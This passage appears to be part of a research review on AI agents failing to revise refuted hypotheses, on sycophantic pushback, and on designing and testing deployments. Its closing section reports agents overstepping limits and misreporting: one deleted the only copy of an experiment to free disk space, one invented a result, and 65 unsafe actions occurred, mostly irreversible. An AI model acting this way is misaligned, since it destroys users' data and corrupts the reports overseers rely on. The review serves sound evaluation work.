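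A correlation doesn't show that better tests cause success, because a stronger model might be better at both testing and finding the rule. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in *Failing to Falsify*. They ran 11 model configurations on number rules like Wason's, with 80 games each and up to 45 guesses per game, then repeated the games with prompts based on methods that help people. In one prompt, they told the model to take a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. In another, they asked it to describe two complementary rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that both kinds of example became worth finding.

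The average success rate of the six configurations with thinking rose from 42% to 56% when averaged over both prompts. With the "opposites" prompt, QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% while writing about 17% fewer tokens per turn, so the improvement did not depend on longer reasoning. The average success rate of the five configurations without thinking rose from 19% to 25% with the "opposites" prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt, possibly because keeping two rules consistent was too difficult for them.

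These results make it likely that poor testing causes some of the failures. They are weaker evidence on whether a model revises its guess once a test has refuted it, because success in these games requires both choosing good tests and revising the guess.

### Long investigations

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied both parts together in simulated laboratory work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra or the metal ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds.

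In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hypothesized that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation contained a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

To find out how common this is, the researchers analysed 626 traces. A model labelled each relevant step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. It then linked steps to each other, for example a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. A program searched the resulting diagrams for particular patterns.

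In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in 26%, it revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it. The results differed considerably between models:

| Share of traces with this pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
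| Hypothesis revised after refuting evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The headline figures sound worse than they are. A trace counts towards the 68% if it leaves even one result unused, so the figure does not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. An agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave a result unused, which may be why Claude, the most successful model, had the highest rate. The rate was higher on tasks with a known procedure (82%) than on tasks that depend on hypotheses (60%). An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, so some of the 71% may be good work.

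Unresolved contradictions are the most direct evidence that agents keep refuted hypotheses. They appear in about a quarter of the traces from Claude and GPT-4o.

### Who labelled the traces?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, although it was also one of the three models tested. Three experts reviewed 25 of the 626 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels. This supports the labels Claude assigned, but the main findings depend on the absence of links. A result counts as unused when no link leads from it to a later step, and a belief counts as fixed when no link connects a hypothesis to a revised version.

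Claude was told to leave out any link it was uncertain about. It also read each trace in short, overlapping sections, so it could easily have missed a revision based on evidence from much earlier. Both would make the agents seem to revise their hypotheses less often than they did. It would be fairer to have experts draw the links themselves, without seeing Claude's, and compare the number of revisions.

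The study is also less informative about reasoning models than its size suggests, because GPT-OSS-120B is probably the only one it tested. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run with or without extended thinking, and it probably ran without, since Ríos-García and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's longer output to its reasoning tokens. GPT-OSS-120B revised hypotheses least often and also had the fewest unresolved contradictions, but these figures are hard to interpret because 41% of its traces contained badly formatted responses. If the labelled text left out its thinking tokens, the figures also omit any revisions it made in them.

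### Would a better start help?

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they started with steps from a successful run. They inserted steps from an earlier run into the agent's history, including the reasoning, tool calls and results, and let the agent continue from there. They inserted either the first one or two steps or almost the entire run, and used both successful and failed runs.

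On tasks with a known procedure, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. Steps from a failed run made little difference, so the agents usually recovered from a bad start. On tasks such as identifying molecules and ions, the success rate rose only when agents received nearly all of a successful run, which left them little to work out.

The experiment measured the agents' success and not whether they revised their hypotheses, so it can't show directly whether they kept refuted ones. It does suggest that a good start isn't enough for an agent to complete a difficult investigation. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. In their statistical analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. But they compared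 only two simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that they didn't test more elaborate designs, such as several agents that criticise one another.

### Finding faults in cloud software

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a study of software failures, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (January 2026) link unrevised beliefs to wrong answers. Large online services consist of many connected programs, and a fault in one can set off alarms in others. The researchers gave six open models the alarms and information about how the programs are connected, and asked for the three most likely causes. They ran 48,000 trials on 300 different faults from two systems.

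Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, ranked the correct fault location and type first in at most 31% of trials on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. The two relevant here are fixing on one hypothesis too early and failing to withdraw a claim that later evidence contradicts. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels on 30 traces and found them reliable.

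When either failure was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. These failures may have led to the wrong diagnoses, but this is only an association. Difficult faults could cause both, since a model that finds no better hypothesis may keep its first one. An experimenter could test for causation by interrupting a model that has settled on a hypothesis, making it consider another and checking whether its accuracy improves.

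### Wrong ideas about unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. The games are useful for finding unrevised hypotheses because every action shows the player whether their idea of the game is right.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played. In 144 recorded attempts, players accepted 15 wrong conclusions and later corrected 11 of them. One player thought a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then found that clicking its end was enough and withdrew the earlier explanation. Only four mistakes went uncorrected, although the true number could be higher because people don't say everything they believe.

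*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that makes a model's beliefs easier to refute by writing its understanding of a game as a Python program and running it against every move seen so far. If the agent has misunderstood a rule, the program predicts the wrong result. The agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. The tests did not isolate the effect of checking the program, so they can't show how much of this success comes from better revision. The paper names better handling of hypotheses as one of the most important next steps.

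### Giving up a correct answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Researchers often treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

Bayes' rule also applies when a user asks "Are you sure?" If users ask this equally often after right and wrong answers, the question is no evidence either way, and a model that was 80% sure should stay at 80%. If they ask it twice as often after wrong answers, the model should drop to 67% and still stand by its answer. Repeating the objection adds little, because someone who was wrong the first time will probably repeat the same mistake. A reason, a new fact or relevant expertise can justify a large change.

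The same model can be both stubborn and too quick to give in, because it can respond differently to evidence and to a user's disagreement. In the example of the dead laptop, a model might keep blaming the battery after the user reports that a new one changed nothing, yet drop the idea at once if the user says "I really don't think it's the battery", which is weaker evidence.

None of the experiments described here tested pushback alone, but DERELAB tested something similar by giving models updates about an unrelated branch of the hierarchy, which shouldn't change the answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these updates. On inheritance problems, it was also 48 points less accurate after contradicting updates, which required it to change its answer, than after supporting ones. GPT-5.1 changed its answer after fewer than 1% of the irrelevant updates, but on default rules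 it answered correctly after only 3.5% of the updates that overturned its conclusion.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model without reasoning, and an irrelevant fact is not the same as an objection. To test reasoning models properly, a researcher could continue each conversation in a set twice, once with a fact that overturns the conclusion and once with an objection that adds no information. A good model would change its answer only in response to the fact. Both versions are needed because a model that always changes its answer would pass a test with only facts, and a model that never does would pass a test with only objections.

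Training may encourage both mistakes. DeepSeek's recipe rewarded accuracy on a single answer to a complete question, which gives a model no practice in responding to facts that arrive later. Training towards human preferences could teach a model to agree with the user, if people tend to rate agreement highly. These experiments did not test either explanation.

### Does more thinking help?

Models without reasoning also keep hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, and in most of these tests they did worse than reasoning models. The best way to isolate the effect of thinking is to run the same model with and without it.

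In DERELAB, thinking nearly eliminated the gap between how Qwen3-32B updated on supporting evidence and how it updated on contradicting evidence. The Qwen3 models were also tested on both forms of the number game, where the result was more complicated. The last two columns of the table give the share of tests that contradicted the model's own guess, calculated from the ratios that Jhaveri and colleagues report.

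| Model | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on | Tests against own guess, off | Tests against own guess, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

With thinking, all three models found the rule more often but tried to refute their own guesses less. Thinking must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting them draw better conclusions from the answers they got. Some of the fall in the last column may just reflect fewer mistakes. A model that can't work out which triples fit its guess will sometimes accidentally propose one that doesn't, and thinking would make this less common.

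This seems to conflict with the word games of Bertolazzi and colleagues, where the best reasoning models tested against their hypotheses far more than ordinary models did. But the reasoning and ordinary models there were different models with different training, so the contrast can't be attributed to thinking alone. In the number games, Gemini 2.5 Pro also tested against its guess much more often than the Qwen3 models did with thinking enabled, and it found 73% of the rules.

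Other comparisons show smaller effects. In the biology study, models tended to overweight early results, and a reasoning trace reduced this bias, changing the odds by about 12%. After the retraining, the version with thinking did slightly worse overall than the version without. Riddell and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the models received all the information at once, they ranked the right diagnosis first in 25% and 26% of trials, respectively, on the easier system. This test required the models to weigh evidence, but not to revise a conclusion after new evidence arrived.

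Thinking therefore seems most useful when the model has already been given the decisive evidence, and less reliable when the model has to find it. Support for this is weak because the clearest comparison involves a single model. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but its gap on default rules was 67 points, the same as Qwen3-32B's with thinking switched off.

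## How should a deployment be built and tested around these limits?

A deployment should use ordinary programs for fixed calculations and comparisons, use the model for steps that need judgment, and check those steps against something other than the model's own assessment. The right design and tests depend on the kind of work. The last column of the table separates remedies that researchers have tested from those only inferred from how models fail.

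| Kind of work | Test to run beforehand | Design that reduces the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long procedures, such as payroll | Full-length runs with known results | A program does the steps, or the model does one step per request | Tested, mostly on puzzles |
| Document and code review | Delete known passages and count how many the model reports | A program finds the differences and the model explains them | Inference |
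| Requests that may lack a fact | Remove a necessary fact from real requests | Required fields, and instructions on when to abstain | Instructions tested, fields inferred |
| Diagnosis and research | Replay solved cases in which the first guess was wrong | Written predictions and a record of contrary results | Partly tested |
| Long agent runs | Plant mistakes in finished runs and see whether the checker finds them | Automatic checks after each stage, backups, limited permissions | Mostly inference |

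### How reliable does each step have to be?

Suppose a payroll procedure has 200 steps and a company wants it to run without error 95% of the time. By the compounding-error formula, the model can make only about one error per 3,900 steps. At one error per 1,000 steps, the procedure would run without error 82% of the time.

A check can make up the difference. Catching and correcting nine errors in ten leaves one error in 10,000 steps and raises success to 98%. Catching only one in three raises it to 88%. So the company has to measure the check as well as the model, for example by planting errors in finished payrolls and counting how many the check finds.

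A company needs about 59 test runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that a procedure succeeds at least 95% of the time, because a procedure that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 59. Ten runs without a failure show only that the success rate is probably above 74%.

Test runs should be as long as the longest real case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed with eight disks, so a pilot with 20 employees is weak evidence of how a model will handle a payroll with 400.

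### Let a program carry out the steps

If someone can state the rule exactly, the model should write a program that applies it, and the computer should run the program. OpenAI's o4-mini failed the five-pair River Crossing puzzle without code and solved it when it could run code, although Khan and colleagues tested this in only a few conversations.

A program also makes mistakes easier to find. A model that works through the payroll itself may get employee 140 wrong and everyone else right. A program with a faulty overtime rule gets the pay wrong for everyone with overtime, so a few test cases with known answers will probably expose the error. The tests should include unusual cases, such as an employee who joined mid-month or took unpaid leave.

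Code handles steps that need judgment poorly, such as deciding whether a note on an expense claim describes a client dinner or a private one. But a program can still keep the list of claims, pass them to the model one at a time and record each answer, so the model doesn't have to keep track of its place in the list.

### One step per request

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, and no tools. The method has three parts:

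- Each request covers one move. The prompt contains the solution method, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
- The system requests the same move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
- The system discards responses that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asks again.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the system waits for a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

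1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

When p is 99.9%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a billion steps, and a million-step run almost always succeeds. A lead of two leaves about one error in a million steps, and the same run succeeds only about a third of the time. A lead of two would be enough for the 200-step payroll, raising its success rate from 82% to 99.98% if errors are independent.

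The method took more than three million requests to solve the 20-disk puzzle, with at least three responses per move. But the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of requests per step rises slowly on longer tasks. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle. A short one would print the same moves in seconds, so the experiment matters for work that a program can't do.

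Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This supports the view that small errors add up over a longer puzzle, not that single moves get harder, at least when each request shows only the current position. The result doesn't show that accuracy also holds steady within one long answer.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a sample of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted responses hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both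 wrong.

### Where voting fails

If the model gets a step wrong more than half the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* found that in Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but usually wrong on a few. At these sizes, single-step requests failed even with voting.

*LEAD* proposes looking further ahead when a model's answers disagree. The model answers a single step several times, and if all the answers match, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, the system asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote on the current move.

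With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% with 13. The larger puzzle takes 195 moves, about as many steps as the payroll example. Each attempt at it used about 7 million tokens (36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million when voting on single moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, using 43.5 million tokens per attempt.

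The hard moves mostly differed between models, so votes from several models might correct an error that one model makes consistently. The paper also suggests numbering the checkers so that the model doesn't have to copy long rows of identical letters. For a payroll, the equivalent would be an identifier on every row. The paper tested neither voting nor numbering.

Both methods need steps that someone can define in advance and answers that a program can compare. They suit a task like assigning each expense claim to one of ten categories. Writing replies to complaints is a poor fit because two good replies will rarely match word for word, and so is an investigation in which each result changes the plan. Both methods also become expensive if every step needs a long document in the prompt.

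Before relying on votes, a company can run a sample of steps 50 times each, as the *LEAD* experiments did, and look for steps that repeatedly produce the same wrong answer. Those steps need a different prompt, a different model or a person.

### How much thinking is worth paying for?

Higher effort settings often add little accuracy. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), who work for the hardware company Lenovo, compared effort settings on several benchmarks, mostly using published results. The last column is calculated from their efficiency scores.

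| Model | Benchmark | Change in setting | Change in accuracy, points | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 2.3 |
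| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 | 1.6 |

The two declines are too small to establish overthinking, which is how Wani and colleagues interpret them. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is about three questions. The results are better evidence that the extra tokens did not help than that they did harm. Gong and colleagues saw a larger decline when they raised o3's effort, but their limit on output length may explain part of it.

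How much thinking helped depended more on the kind of task than on its difficulty. Compared with no thinking, it helped most per token on competition mathematics, where each step depends on the last, and very little on questions that mainly require knowledge. Thinking tokens made up a median of 95% of a reasoning run's cost. An agent that looks up a record, reformats it and plans a schedule may therefore need high effort only for the schedule.

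Wani and colleagues recommend starting at medium or high effort on a representative set of tasks, trying the next setting up, and keeping it only if the gain is worth the cost. Developers should run the same tasks at both settings and count how many the higher one fixes and how many it breaks. If it fixes 14 of 200 tasks and breaks 4, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it fixes 6 and breaks 4, it may have made no difference.

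It also helps to record how many responses use up their token budget. If accuracy falls at a higher reasoning-effort setting because more responses are cut off, the remedy is a larger budget.

### What to do when token counts drop

A company can log the number of thinking tokens alongside the size of each task, such as the number of nurses on a rota. If the model uses fewer tokens on rotas for 40 nurses than on rotas for 8, someone should check whether the large rotas are complete and follow the rules. If they fall short, the company can try a higher reasoning-effort setting or split the rota by ward, and see whether the results improve. This advice is an inference from the puzzle experiments, which did not test token counts as a warning sign.

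A drop in token use is not a fault in itself. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor with almost the same accuracy. Much of what agents write is also unnecessary. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model mark passages that an agent could do without, such as repeating a plan or rereading an unchanged file. Removing such passages as the agents worked cut 41–46% of their reasoning and largely preserved their results on two benchmarks.

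Cutting this text can still lower performance. When Zeng and colleagues removed the marked text after the first turn of runs on MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use, the share of solved tasks fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Removing it after the second or third turn did no measurable harm. A company that trims its agents' working should compare results before and after, as it would when changing an effort setting.

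### Finding what is missing

When two versions of a document exist, a program should compare them, because it won't overlook a deleted line, whereas the best models in AbsenceBench missed many. The model can then explain what each deletion means, which it does much better than finding deletions. For the contract in the first example, the program would list the termination clause among the deletions, and the model would explain that neither party can now end the contract early.

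The program can't distinguish a deleted clause from a moved or reworded one, because all three show up as missing lines. The model or a lawyer has to check whether the missing text appears elsewhere or in different words. In scanned documents, text recognition errors also look like changes, so the recognized text has to be checked first.

Often there is no earlier version, so the reviewer needs a list of what the document should contain, and the model should check the items one at a time. Checking this way helped in the medical-notes test by Fox and colleagues, but the model still missed most omissions, so a clinic couldn't rely on this method alone.

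To test a review system, a company can take 50 of its own documents, delete one important passage from each, and mix them with 50 intact ones. The company should count both the deletions the system finds and its false alarms.

Requests with missing facts need a different remedy, because models often detect that a fact is missing and answer anyway. A form with required fields can collect the facts that a task always needs. For other facts, the instructions should specify when the model should ask, state an assumption or decline. Instructions on when to decline worked in the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. Testers should remove one necessary fact from real requests, then run both the incomplete and complete versions to see how the model responds.

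### Keeping hypotheses on record

For diagnosis and research, the agent can write down what it expects before each test, including the result that would count against its hypothesis. For instance, before recommending a new laptop battery, it would write that if the laptop still won't start with a new one, the battery is not the cause. If the user then reports that result, the agent already has a written record that it contradicts the hypothesis.

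Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system of this kind, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register, with a testable prediction and the probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is sound. The software never deletes an entry, and it lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 80% or above and as refuted only at 20% or below.

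They tested the protocol on three questions in materials science. In each, the agent had to find out which crystal structures a computer simulation favours for a family of compounds, and why. With GPT-5.5, the agent settled every hypothesis as supported, refuted or shelved. Its confidence in one explanation rose from 45% to 83% after two tests, while its confidence in a textbook explanation fell from 50% to 14%.

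The researchers also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, in three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. With the protocol, a belief update followed a piece of evidence 78% of the time. This comparison favors the protocol because it includes a tool for updating beliefs, which the planning agent lacked, and each use of the tool that changed a probability counted as an update.

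Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare how often the two agents reached the right answer. The agent also judged the quality of its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 70% confidence was overturned, so either the agent was right to be confident or it didn't test these hypotheses hard enough. Weaker models used the protocol less well, and GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unsettled.

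The protocol therefore gives a person a clear record to inspect, but there is no evidence yet that it makes an agent more likely to abandon a wrong hypothesis. This fits Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the choice between two simple scaffolds made little difference to success. The researchers also propose having someone other than the agent assess the evidence, which is sensible, but they have not tested it.

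The evidence is better for prompts that tell the model to look for counterexamples. These prompts helped reasoning models in Jhaveri and colleagues' number games, but we don't know whether they help as much in diagnosing a broken laptop or a failing server.

A company can test its system on solved cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong. The tester reveals the facts in their original order and records the model's diagnosis after each one. Some cases should be repeated with an empty objection ("I don't think that's right") in place of the decisive fact, to check that the model doesn't change its diagnosis just because someone objected.

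### Can another model find the mistake?

Current models are poor at locating the step where a long run went wrong, which limits the use of a second model as a checker. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Traverse, from 1,423 real agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake, and asked six models to find it. The table shows results for three of the models on software tasks, where runs average 28 steps. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

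| Checker | Found the first mistake | Came within three steps | Flagged failed runs | Flagged good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

The best result on terminal tasks was 32.3%. Some misses may occur because it is unclear which step counts as the first mistake, since the people who marked the runs didn't always agree.

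Rahman and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that models are much better at telling whether a run failed than where. The best F1 score for detecting failed runs was 70% on software tasks and 88% on terminal tasks, but a checker that flagged every run as failed would score 68% and 86%, because so many of the runs had failed. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the good runs, which would give a reviewer a lot of unnecessary reading.

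Models did better on the shorter runs in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, was right on 65.8% of 1,000 runs. A model was right if it located the first error, or if it found none in a run without errors, so this score isn't directly comparable with the Traverse results. The two strongest models examined in detail tended to label doubtful steps as correct. Thinking helped some models but not all. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.7% to 46.0%, while GPT-5.2 scored 58.3% without thinking and 57.5% with it.

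Training can improve a checker. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with every step labelled as correct or incorrect, and report that it located the first mistake in a run better than the large models did. When they used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of biology tasks unlike anything in its training.

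Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the largest of these gains comes from seven or eight tasks. The preprint still contains placeholders for missing results. Choosing among attempts also means paying for several complete runs, and it is impractical if a run changes something in the world, such as by sending an email or making a payment.

### Checks built into the work

An automatic check during the run may help more than a review afterwards. In the Traverse data, agents on software tasks overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time, but still solved the task in 72% of runs with a mistake. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their mistake, but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because an agent can learn from a failing software test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. The two kinds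 of task differ in other ways, and the researchers treat this comparison as preliminary.

Early checks matter because mistakes cluster. On software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. This is partly because difficult tasks produce more mistakes throughout, but an agent that builds on a wrong result will also make further mistakes. The compounding-error formula assumes that errors are independent, so it is only a rough guide for agents.

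For a payroll, a program could confirm after each stage that every employee appears exactly once, that the payments add up to the total, and that no payment has changed by more than, say, 20% since last month. These checks won't catch a rule that the model has misread in a plausible way, so someone also has to recalculate a few randomly chosen payslips from the original rule.

### Correct results from faulty runs

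An agent can reach the correct final result even if some of its steps are wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the kind of task. Some of these mistakes were harmless because the agent corrected them or they didn't affect the answer. But the same kinds of mistakes may cause a failure on another task, and a company that checks only final results won't see them.

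Other mistakes do lasting damage. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, the agent invented a result instead of computing it. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a simple filter isn't enough.

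Preventing such damage is safer than looking for it later. An agent can work on a copy of the data, without permission to delete the original, and ask a person before it sends anything or makes a payment. Invented results were most common in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. For those tasks, the agent should provide its code and data with the answer, so that someone can rerun the calculation from the start. These precautions are standard practice in computing, but none of the experiments described here measured how much they help with AI agents.
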